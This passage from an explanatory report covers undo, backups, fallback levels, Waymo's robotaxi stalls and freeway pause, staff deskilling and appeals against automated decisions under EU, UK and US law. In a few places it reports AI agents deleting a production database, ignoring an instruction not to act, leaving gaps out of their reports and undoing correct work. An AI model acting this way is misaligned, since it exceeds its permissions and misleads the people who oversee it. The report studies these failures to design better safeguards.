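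The 48-hour delay is the most frustrating entry in the table, because Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through its website two days to change their minds. The delay didn't apply when a program sent the request directly. Railway has since applied it to both.

The delay still doesn't cover every way of losing data. In May, a customer posting as muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in *Production Data Loss* after replacing a volume. The customer was told on Railway's forum that a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period, but one that the customer has wiped, meaning emptied, does not. Railway's *Backups* states that wiping a volume still deletes all its backups. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* therefore advises customers to keep copies elsewhere and to practise restoring them, recording how long it takes and how old the copy was.

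### Noticing the mistake in time

Undo worked for PocketOS partly because the mistake was obvious. Crane knew within minutes that the database was gone, so a two-day undo window would have been more than enough. If an agent had instead changed the return dates on a few hundred bookings, the changes might have gone unnoticed for weeks.

Backups also expire. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If a company uses all three schedules and an agent corrupts some records on 1 June, every scheduled backup from before the corruption will have expired by the end of August.

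- If staff notice on 4 June, they can use a daily backup from just before the error.
- If they notice on 11 June, every daily backup contains the error, and the best clean copy may be a week older than the error.
- If they notice in mid-July, only a monthly backup is clean.
- By September, every remaining backup contains the error.

When a mistake is discovered late, restoring the database could also erase more of the work done since. Railway's point-in-time recovery reduces this risk by creating a separate copy of the database as it stood at a chosen moment, up to about four weeks back, while the live one keeps running. Staff can then copy back only the damaged records.

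In the formula for a series of safeguards, the catch rate of undo is roughly the share of errors people notice in time multiplied by the share of those they can reverse. If people notice half the errors in time and can reverse 80% of those, undo corrects 40% of all errors. Better backups can raise that to 50% at most, unless people also notice more errors.

Agents can look for their own mistakes, but they overlook some. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, combine two triggers. The agent can request a review when it suspects a problem, and a model also reviews the work at intervals, whether or not the agent has asked. The number of steps until the next review is

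L = L_min + (1 − ρ) × (L_max − L_min)

where ρ is the reviewer's rating of urgency, from 0 to 1. With limits of 5 and 25 steps, a rating of 0.2 gives 21 steps and a rating of 0.9 gives 7. If the reviewer decides to go back, the system returns to the latest saved point that removes the cause of the failure, to preserve as much good work as possible. It also keeps notes on what went wrong, so that the agent doesn't repeat the mistake.

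The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points on three benchmarks. The software could restore the agent's whole environment in those tests, but a company cannot do that once an email has reached a customer.

### Why undo can make agents act more readily

When Zhao and colleagues told models that an action was reversible and gave them a tool for restoring the record, models that had previously held back acted more often. Since agents often don't report uncertainty, software should notify the user after each reversible change instead of relying on the agent to do so.

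A system can sensibly act without asking more often if undo actually reduces the loss from mistakes. In the earlier online shop example, a wrong part cost £40, and asking the customer was worthwhile when the chance of error was above 2%. Suppose customers can now cancel free of charge within an hour, and half of those with a wrong order do so. The average loss from a wrong order falls to £20, so asking is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 4%.

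But if the designer assumes that 90% of those customers will cancel, the estimated loss falls to £4 and the break-even point rises to 20%. The assistant will then place many doubtful orders without asking, and half the customers whose orders are wrong won't notice in time to cancel. A shop can avoid this by first measuring what share of wrong orders customers actually cancel, and only then letting the assistant ask fewer questions.

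An agent can also do damage by undoing something that was right. In tests by Mao and colleagues, someone wrongly blamed correct work for a fault. More false admissions of fault remained with the gate on irreversible actions than with the written rule, but the gate still protected the work because an agent that had wrongly accepted blame couldn't simply act on it.

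## Falling back to reduced service when something fails

Recovering lost data can take days, as it did at PocketOS, and customers still need service in the meantime. Organisations therefore plan a **fallback**, a reduced service they can switch to when part of a system fails or becomes unreliable. To plan one, they have to work out which failures could hurt someone and what can safely keep running without the failed part.

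### A fault tree for a train door

A **fault tree** starts from a harmful event and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. *Planning for Mistakes* describes one for a driverless train whose door closes on a passenger. A camera system watches the doorway, and a pressure sensor in the door detects anything caught in it. If someone is standing in the doorway, the door can trap them in either of these ways:

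- The camera system **and** the pressure sensor both fail.
  - The camera system fails if the model is wrong, **or** the camera breaks, **or** the light is too poor.
  - The pressure sensor fails if the sensor breaks, **or** the software that reads it crashes.
- **Or** an operator has switched off both safeguards with a manual override.

The tree lists no causes for the model being wrong, because engineers can rarely establish why a model made a particular mistake.

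A **minimal cut set** is a set of failures that together cause the harm, but would not if any one of them were prevented. This tree has seven. Six are pairs of one of the three camera failures and one of the two sensor failures, and the seventh is the override alone. Without the pressure sensor, each of the three camera failures would also cause the harm by itself.

To illustrate what the pressure sensor adds, suppose the camera system misses one in 1,000 people in the doorway, the sensor misses one in 10,000, and an operator has wrongly overridden both safeguards one time in a million.

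| Design | Chance of trapping a person in the doorway |
|---|---|
| Camera system only | 1,001 in a million |
| Camera system and one pressure sensor | 1.1 in a million |
| Camera system and two pressure sensors | 1.0 in a million |

The first sensor cuts the risk by a factor of about 900. The second adds almost nothing, because the override accounts for over 90% of the remaining risk. The railway would do better to restrict who can use the override.

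The calculation assumes that the camera system and the sensor fail independently. If they share a power supply, and the door can still close when the supply fails, that failure is an eighth cut set with only one member. If its probability were one in 100,000, it would be far more dangerous than the other seven together.

Engineers can also remove a cause. If the door stays open whenever the sensor's software crashes, three of the original seven cut sets disappear.

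### Listing each component's failures

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the other direction. Engineers list each component, the ways it can fail, and what each failure would do to the whole system. Two rows for the train's camera model might look like this:

| Failure | Effect | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a person in the doorway | The door may close on them | A pressure sensor |
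| Reports a person who isn't there | The train can't leave | An override for a remote operator |

The second row wouldn't appear in a fault tree that starts from a trapped passenger, because a false alarm doesn't trap anyone. But that row's remedy is the override, which is the one event in the fault tree that can cause the harm by itself. Engineers who used only FMEA might add the override to prevent delays and miss the danger it creates, so it makes sense to use both methods.

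Neither method finds everything. In a related technique, engineers work through prompt words such as "more", "less" and "late". For a robotaxi company's remote support staff, "more" leads engineers to ask what happens when far more cars than usual request help at once.

### A fallback sequence for customer service

Suppose an online shop has an AI assistant that answers questions, changes orders and issues refunds. The shop could define five levels of service, with a rule for moving down to each level and another for moving back up. The thresholds here are invented.

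| Level | What customers can do | What triggers the move down to it | What permits a return to the level above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | Ask questions, change orders, get refunds | – | – |
| Read-only service | Ask questions and look up orders | The database lacks a change that the assistant reported making | Engineers have fixed the cause, and 200 test changes have all succeeded |
| Rule-based menu | Track a parcel or print a returns label | The model stops responding, or staff find errors in over 3% of a sample of its answers | The model passes a fixed test, then serves 5% of customers for a day without trouble |
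| Human staff | Ask for anything, after a wait | The menu software fails | The menu has run for 30 minutes without a fault |
| Closure with a notice | Read what has failed, when to try again and whom to phone in an emergency | The wait for staff passes 15 minutes | The wait has stayed under five minutes for half an hour |

The triggers use the database, a sample checked by staff and the length of the queue. None relies on the model's own confidence, which may stay high while its answers get worse. The read-only level also has to restrict the assistant's actual access, because an instruction not to change orders could fail as Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent did.

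The condition for returning to a level of service is stricter than the condition for leaving it. If the shop closed its queue when the wait reached 15 minutes and reopened it at 14, the wait would soon pass the limit again, and the queue would open and close all afternoon. A wider gap between the two thresholds, which engineers call hysteresis, helps prevent this.

A customer with an unusual problem should be able to reach a person at any level of service. The menu comes before human staff in the sequence because it can serve everyone at once. If the assistant normally handles 90 of every 100 enquiries, sending all 100 to staff would give them ten times their usual work.

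### Why stopping is safe for a chatbot but may be dangerous for a car

Closing the shop's chat does little harm, since most customers can come back tomorrow. A shutdown is more dangerous in a moving car. *Beyond Fail-Safe* (Bhanot, 2026) contrasts a website that shows an error page with a self-driving car travelling at 65 miles an hour. If the car's computer took three seconds to restart at that speed, the car would travel almost 90 metres with nothing controlling it.

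The car therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning that something must keep steering and braking until the car reaches a safe place to stop. Bhanot describes a controller with three states. In the normal state, the AI drives freely. In the degraded state, the car might drive at no more than 35 miles an hour and double its distance from the vehicle ahead. In the last state, it moves to the shoulder, stops and alerts the emergency services (a minimal risk manoeuvre).

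A single bad sensor reading shouldn't stop a car on a motorway, so the controller keeps a fault score. In the sample code, the score rises by 1.5 for every second a sensor reports a fault and falls by 1 for every second it doesn't. The car enters the degraded state at a score of 3 and begins its emergency stop at 6. It returns to normal only when the score is back to 0.

If a plastic bag covers a sensor for three seconds, the car slows down after two seconds and returns to normal five seconds after the bag blows away. If a stone smashes the sensor, the emergency stop begins after four seconds. Because the sample code uses only the score to determine the state, a car that had begun an emergency stop would start driving normally again if the fault disappeared for a few seconds. That is fine for a plastic bag, but a sensor with a loose connection could fail again at full speed. It would be safer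 to require an inspection after an emergency stop.

Slowing down can also resolve the doubt. The National Academies give the example of a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. It should slow down and move closer, because its cameras may then recognise the object.

A stopped car can still be a hazard. The industry calls a stable stopped state that reduces crash risk a "minimal risk condition," and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard. He writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car arguably belongs in a lower category of automation if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help where a human driver wouldn't.

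### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment.

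According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the state's Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic lights failed around noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and staff took longer to answer. Some cars sat at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

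Most crossings went well, and the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more from which they could not proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports this as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure counts stops, including repeat stops by the same car and some stops caused by ordinary traffic. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest.

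The city describes the consequences in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A disabled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The city cautions that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

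Reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Ending new rides doesn't clear already stopped cars from the road. A company that plans to shut down in an emergency therefore also has to plan how to bring its vehicles back, and check whether doing so depends on the same overloaded staff.

### How a queue of requests grows

A remote support team can cope for hours and then fall behind within minutes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff can clear 40 requests a minute. If 30 arrive each minute, few cars wait long. If 100 arrive, the queue grows by 60 a minute, so after ten minutes 600 requests are waiting. A new request then has to wait 600 ÷ 40 = 15 minutes. In general,

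backlog = (arrivals per minute − capacity per minute) × minutes

delay = backlog ÷ capacity per minute

The queue also lasts much longer than the surge. If arrivals drop back to 30 a minute, staff reduce the backlog by only ten a minute and need another hour to clear it. The surge may generate more requests, because a stopped car can block others, which then need help too. Smith noted that images from the power cut showed robotaxis blocking each other.

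The company could hire for the worst case, but that would take two and a half times as many staff, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day. It could spend less by sorting the queue by urgency. If five of the 100 requests each minute come from cars blocking emergency vehicles, staff can answer those five almost at once and still clear 35 others. The company can also reduce the number of requests. If the cars can safely resolve 60% of them without help, arrivals fall to 40 a minute and the queue stops growing.

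Waymo has adopted versions of the last two. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. According to SFCTA, the company has also created a system for prioritising problems. But with fewer confirmations, staff could also catch fewer mistakes. The loss of protection depends on how often staff used to tell a car not to go, and Waymo has not included that figure in its explanations.

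Staffing levels are also unclear. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site that covered a city hearing in March 2026. If all 70 had been on duty and had helped only the cars in the affected area, there would have been one assistant for every 12 cars. At the hearing, the company declined to give its actual ratio of remote staff to cars.

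The self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "system failure" for cases where components that each work as intended interact in a way nobody anticipated. Asking a person is a good safeguard for a single car at a single dark traffic light. A power cut causes hundreds of cars to request help at once, which weakens the safeguard just when it is needed, much as the failure of a shared power supply would disable both safeguards on the train door.

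A waiting car therefore also needs a fallback for when no answer comes, such as pulling over after a minute. Adding staff can't replace this fallback. Smith points out that if the power cut had also taken down wireless communications, the cars couldn't have received any help.

### The November 2026 withdrawal from freeways

In November 2026 Waymo reduced its service in a more orderly way. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, although the order applied only in California.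 It continued city service, at more than half a million rides a week, and kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo applied graceful degradation to a whole business. It stopped driving on the roads where regulators had found the problem and kept serving the others. It could do this because a car can usually take a slower route through the city.

The two cases involve different kinds of error. At the dark traffic lights, the cars detected their own uncertainty and stopped, which is a non-understanding. The cars that entered the closure apparently detected no reason to stop, which is closer to a misunderstanding. A fallback that depends on the car's own uncertainty can't catch a misunderstanding, so the trigger had to come from outside the car. Better detectors will help only partly. The National Academies warn that a detector that uses machine learning to judge whether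 a vehicle is within its operating limits will make mistakes of its own.

Waymo had also restored its freeway service too early once before. It paused freeway rides in May 2026 after similar incidents. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that in June, Waymo told federal regulators its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. It gradually restored the rides from late July, but the DMV found that its cars were still entering work zones. The DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

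To be 95% confident that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000 freeway closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 typical encounters in a row without a mistake. Waymo calculates that its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, but this doesn't show how often they wrongly enter freeway closures, because very few of those miles can have been at one.

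### Silent degradation

Waymo announced that it was pausing freeway rides, so passengers knew what was unavailable. In **silent degradation**, by contrast, a system delivers less than usual and its users can't tell.

When a feature stops working without warning, the harm depends on what users infer from the lack of output. If an email program stops suggesting replies, people notice and write their own. If a grammar checker stops underlining words, the page looks the same as one without mistakes. A failed fraud detector or obstacle detector is dangerous for the same reason, because users normally take the absence of an alarm to mean that there is no problem.

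A backup can hide a failure. A train door may have two cameras, with software that switches to the second when the first breaks. The door works as well as before, but if nobody is told about the switch, nobody will repair the first camera, and the door will have no working camera when the second one breaks. Every automatic switch to a backup should therefore alert whoever is responsible for repairs.

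AI agents add a further difficulty because they report on their own work and may not mention what they left out. Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up sales from 12 regional files, and one file is missing. A total from 11 files looks like a total from 12. The manager might notice if the missing region were the largest, but probably not if it were small.

Ordinary software can show the gap without relying on the model. It can record which files the task required and which the agent opened, then print "11 of 12 files read" next to the total. At the read-only level, the shop's assistant needs a similar on-screen notice that it can't change orders. Otherwise, a customer may take "I've noted your new address" to mean that the parcel will go there.

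### When staff lose the skill to take over

Falling back to human staff works only if they can still do the job. They need practice to keep their skills, and they get little of it when the AI system is reliable.

The best-known medical evidence comes from four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that doctors performed without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

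That is a large drop for such a short time, and the doctors were experienced. But this was an observational study, so the patients or the workload may also have changed between the two periods. The drop could also plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study can't show whether the doctors had lost a skill or had become less attentive without the AI's prompts, but a hospital whose AI has just failed would miss growths in either case.

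Evidence from aviation suggests that some skills fade faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument.

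If the same is true in an office, a short test of whether staff can operate the old system will overstate how ready they are. An employee who has spent a year approving refunds the assistant proposed may remember every screen but still struggle to decide a disputed claim without its help.

Organisations can preserve the skill by having staff keep using it. The shop could send 5% of ordinary enquiries to staff who work without the assistant, which costs more per enquiry but gives them regular practice. It could also switch the assistant off for an hour each month and measure how long customers wait and how many mistakes staff make. Similarly, San Francisco's SFMTA asked the state to require robotaxi companies to have emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, and to test those plans with city agencies in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on the road.

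## How an appeal against an automated decision works

Some wrong decisions get past every check because nobody inside the organisation has the facts that would expose them, though the person affected often does. An **appeal** is that person's request for someone to review the decision and, if it is wrong, change it.

Suppose an online marketplace's fraud detector wrongly flags a potter as a bot because she added 300 listings in 40 minutes, late at night, from a city where she had never logged in. She had spent a month writing the descriptions in a spreadsheet, then uploaded them from a hotel during a trade fair. The marketplace's logs don't show any of this. Running the detector on the same logs again would usually repeat the error, but her spreadsheet and hotel bill would give the marketplace new information.

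The potter also notices the mistake at once, because her shop has closed. Appeals are much worse at finding bots that the detector missed, because a bot's operator won't complain and the cheated buyers may not know whom to blame. An organisation that learns about its detector only from appeals will therefore hear about many false alarms but very few misses.

### From notice to further recourse

People can't appeal a decision they don't know about. A job applicant whom software has ranked 400th may hear nothing. A seller whose listings have dropped in the search results may blame lower sales on a slow month. Even if a marketplace sends a notice, the seller won't see it if it goes to an inbox inside the account the marketplace has just closed.

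The notice has to give reasons that the person can answer. If the only reason given is "suspicious activity", the potter can't tell that the upload caused the block, so she may send proof of her address instead of the spreadsheet. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that people can't detect or challenge errors without knowing how a decision was made. It quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who says that what an explanation should contain depends on what the person may do with it. Someone with a right to correct errors has to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination has to see which factors affected the decision.

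The person then has to file an appeal. Someone whose account is locked can't use a form that requires a login, and a 200-character box with no attachments leaves little room for the new evidence that makes the appeal worth hearing. Fees and short deadlines also deter people with good cases, especially when the decision has just cut off their income.

While the appeal is pending, the organisation has to choose between leaving the decision in force and suspending it. Let q be the probability that the decision is wrong, H the daily harm to the person if it stays in force, and B the daily harm to others if the organisation suspends a decision that was right. Suspending it does less harm on average when

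**q × H > (1 − q) × B**

Suppose the block costs the potter £80 a day, and a real fraudster in her place would cost buyers £400 a day. If 10% of such blocks are wrong, suspending this one would save her an average of £8 a day and cost buyers an average of £360, so the block should stay. It should be suspended only when the probability of a mistake exceeds 83%, which might happen once she has sent convincing documents.

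A partial suspension can change the answer. The marketplace could reopen the shop but hold the money from each sale until the buyer confirms delivery. If that reduced the harm from a real fraudster to £5 a day and saved an honest seller £70, reopening would be worthwhile even with a 10% chance that the seller is honest (an expected saving of £7 against an expected harm of £4.50). For a welfare payment that covers someone's rent, H may be so large that the payment should continue until the review is over.

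After a successful appeal, the marketplace still has to repair the damage. Reopening the account doesn't release frozen earnings, restore the shop's place in search results or correct a fraud warning already sent to a payment company. If nobody changes the detector or records an exception, the potter's next large upload will probably get her blocked again. Staff should also look for other sellers with the same pattern, because when one faulty rule produces thousands of wrong decisions, as in Australia's Robodebt welfare-debt scheme, correcting only the decisions that people appeal leaves most of the harm in place.

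If the organisation rejects the appeal, the person may be able to turn to an outside body, such as a regulator or a court. This matters most when the organisation has misread its own rules, since its reviewers are likely to misread them again. An outside appeal doesn't help when it costs more than the person has lost, or when nobody tells them it exists.

### The potter's appeal under two procedures

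| Step | Weak procedure | Sound procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A message in the account she can't open | An email and a text message |
| Reasons | "Suspicious activity" | "Our software flagged 300 new listings in a short time from a new location" |
| Filing | A form behind the login, with no attachments | A link that works without a login, accepts files and suggests useful evidence |
| Meanwhile | Shop closed and earnings frozen | Shop reopens, with payments held, once she has confirmed her identity |
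| Review | The detector runs again on the same logs | A person reads the spreadsheet and the hotel bill |
| Remedy | None | Payments released, search position restored, an exception recorded |
| Further recourse | Not mentioned | Names of outside bodies that can hear the dispute |

Under the weak procedure, the potter finds the form after three days with the help of a friend's account. The detector returns the same score, and she is told by email that her appeal has failed after "careful review". She opens a second account to fill her outstanding orders, and the marketplace closes that one for evading a ban. She now has a real violation on her record, which makes any later appeal harder to win. Three weeks at £80 a day cost her £1,680.

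Under the sound procedure, she uploads her identity document on the first evening and the shop reopens the next day. A reviewer clears her on the fourth day. She loses about a day's sales and waits a few days for some of her money.

The identity document that *Planning for Mistakes* suggests shows that a real person is behind the account. But a real person can run a bot, so someone at the marketplace still needs to look at how she created the listings. If uploading the document unlocked everything automatically, any fraudster with a passport could get through.

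### What independent review requires

A review is useful only if it could reach a different result. The simplest test is to ask what the reviewer can see that the original system could not. In the potter's case, the reviewer can see the spreadsheet, and a good reviewer could also ask for more evidence, such as the file's edit history. Without new evidence, a reviewer can still catch a misapplied rule but can't tell that the facts were misleading.

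The reviewer also needs authority to reverse the decision. If a reviewer can reject an appeal with one click but needs a manager's signature to grant it, rejecting will be the easier choice in every doubtful case, even if nobody intended that. A screen with no button for overriding the software has the same effect, and so do bonuses for speed if granting an appeal takes longer.

Organisations can easily overlook how much time reviewers need. A reviewer who must close 200 appeals in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. If appeals like the potter's take ten minutes each to read, the same reviewer can handle only 42. An organisation that keeps the target at 200 is accepting that reviewers won't read the documents.

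Lastly, the reviewer should see the facts that triggered the flag, including the 300 listings, and record a first opinion before seeing the machine's score. A reviewer who starts with "97% likely to be a bot" may defer to it, a tendency called automation bias. To test for this, the marketplace could send a sample of appeals to two reviewers and show the score to only one of them. If the reviewers who see it reject many more appeals, the score is influencing them. That doesn't prove they are wrong, because the score is also evidence, so someone would have to thoroughly investigate a few of the cases where the two reviewers disagreed.

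A language model could do part of this work. It can read the potter's documents within seconds of her filing, and they contain evidence that the detector lacked. It may also accept a well-forged invoice as real, and a fraudster can use another model to write one. The organisation may be free to use a model to sort and summarise appeals, but several laws require a person to take part.

### Legal rights in December 2026

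| Law | Who can use it | What they can contest | Role of a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | Anyone the decision concerns | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Must intervene on request if the decision rests on consent or a contract |
| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 17, 20 and 21 | Users whom a platform restricts, and people whose reports of illegal content it rejects | Removal or demotion of content, loss of payments, suspension or closure of an account | Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which can't be solely automated |
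| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People who consider that a decision based on high-risk AI has harmed their health, safety or rights | Nothing directly, as it gives a right to an explanation | None required |
| UK data protection regulation, Articles 22A–22D | Anyone the decision concerns | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Must intervene on request |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Consumers | Wrong or incomplete information in a consumer report | None required |

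#### The EU data protection regulation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with serious effects. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions: the person has given explicit consent, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. When the exception is consent or a contract, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own safeguards.

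The word "solely" might let an organisation escape the article by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed one version of this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculated scores, and lenders decided whom to accept. The court ruled that the score itself counts as the automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. Otherwise SCHUFA could have said that the lender made the decision, even though the lender knew little about how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

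A second ruling covers the explanation a person is owed. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit insufficient. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data.

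Dun & Bradstreet had objected that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that national law can't impose a blanket ban on access for that reason. Instead, the company can give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in access and decides how much the customer may see.

#### The Digital Services Act

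The potter would probably rely on the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which sets out a much more detailed procedure. Under Article 17, a service that hosts users' content must tell them what it has restricted, which facts it relied on, whether it used automated means and how to seek redress. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. If the complaint shows the restriction was unjustified, the platform must reverse it without undue delay.

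Under Article 21, the user may also take the dispute to any certified out-of-court body. The body normally has 90 days to decide. If the user wins, the platform pays the fees, but it doesn't have to accept the result. A user who needs a binding decision still has to go to court.

Gaps in the rules could affect the potter. Articles 20 and 21 generally don't apply to small firms, and the duty to give reasons has an exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, such as spam that bots spread. The exception doesn't cover her listings if she isn't a bot, but the marketplace believes she is one, so it may withhold the reasons she needs to correct that mistake. A careful platform would send reasons whenever it blocks an established account, regardless of its detector's result.

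#### The AI Act

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person affected by a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system may ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). This applies even when a human made the final decision. High-risk uses include employment, education and access to essential services. The article applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right, so the GDPR will often apply instead.

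The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and Article 86 began to apply then too. But the amendments that the European Parliament and Council (2026) adopted in the summer postponed the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. Until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, so Article 86 has no practical effect. The European Commission had explained this to member states in slides included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025).

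Some people may have to wait longer, because the AI Act covers systems already in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer that keeps using an unchanged hiring system from 2027 may therefore owe applicants no explanation under Article 86. BEUC also wants guidelines that would have organisations explain significant decisions without being asked, and give reasons whenever they refuse to explain one.

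#### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK kept the EU's Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The new articles took effect in February 2026 and let organisations make many more significant decisions by software alone. In return, organisations must tell people about these decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the outcome. The old restrictions largely remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

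These duties apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The new articles don't define that phrase, but they require organisations to consider how far the decision relied on profiling when judging whether involvement was meaningful. A minister can issue regulations that settle particular cases. Until then, it is unclear whether a decision falls outside the rules if an employee approves every recommendation in a few seconds.

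In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act has given people a narrower right for decades. A lender, employer or landlord who turns someone down because of a consumer report must tell them so and name the agency that supplied the report. The person can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything that is inaccurate or that it can't verify. However, nobody has to reconsider the original application. If the report was accurate but the lender's model produced an absurd result from it, the person can't contest that result under this law.

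### Objections to offering appeals

Human review is expensive, and a large platform may block thousands of accounts a day. By the earlier rule for when a question is worth asking, review is worthwhile when p × k × L exceeds c. Suppose a review costs £15 (c) and corrects 80% of wrong blocks (k), and each wrong block would otherwise cost a seller £1,680 (L). Review is then worthwhile if more than about 1.1% of appeals (p) are justified. But the marketplace pays the £15, while the seller bears nearly all of the loss. If the marketplace would lose only £60 in commission, it would save money by refusing reviews unless more than about 31% of appeals were justified. This difference is a good argument for legally requiring platforms to offer appeals and for charging them when a user wins.

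Appeals are also slow. A potter who gets her shop back in January has still lost her Christmas sales. Organisations can shorten the wait by letting software sort the appeals, so that staff first see those with strong new evidence or a large daily loss. Letting software grant the obvious ones automatically would be faster still, but the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on all complaints, including those the user wins. Delay is a stronger argument for offering temporary relief during an appeal than for having no appeals, because without an appeal the wrong decision would last indefinitely.

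Bad actors can file appeals too, and language models let them write thousands of plausible ones. A platform that reopened every account on request would make its detector pointless. The Digital Services Act allows platforms to warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded complaints, and then to stop processing their complaints temporarily. This does little to stop a fraudster who uses each account only once. Platforms can protect themselves better by asking for evidence that an honest seller already has but a fraudster would find hard to fake a thousand times, such as a code from a letter sent to a business address. This also burdens honest sellers, and those without a fixed address may need another way to support their appeal.

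The hardest objection to answer is that explanations can help fraudsters evade controls. If the marketplace tells the potter that 300 listings in 40 minutes triggered the block, a fraudster who receives the same message will upload more slowly next time. With enough accounts, the fraudster can find the limit by trial and error. The Court of Justice's approach partly answers this, because explaining which data mattered doesn't require publishing the formula. The marketplace can mention a large upload from a new location without revealing the threshold or how much each factor counted.

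How much this protects depends on the signal. Upload speed is easy to change, so even a vague reason can help a dishonest seller avoid detection. A mismatch between the names on a bank account and an identity document is much harder to fix, and an honest seller can often explain it easily, for example with a marriage certificate. If a signal has to stay secret, the marketplace can show it to an outside reviewer who also hears from the seller. Because the seller can't see the full case against her, the reviewer needs to ask questions that bring out the facts she would have volunteered had she known the reason.

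## How many mistakes appeals correct

Even a sound appeals procedure corrects only the decisions that people contest. The share of adverse decisions that appeals reverse is

**share appealed × overturn rate**

where the **overturn rate** is the share of reviewed appeals in which the reviewer changes the original decision. If 10% of blocked sellers appeal and a marketplace reinstates half of those, appeals reverse 5% of its blocks.

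### Denied care in Medicare Advantage

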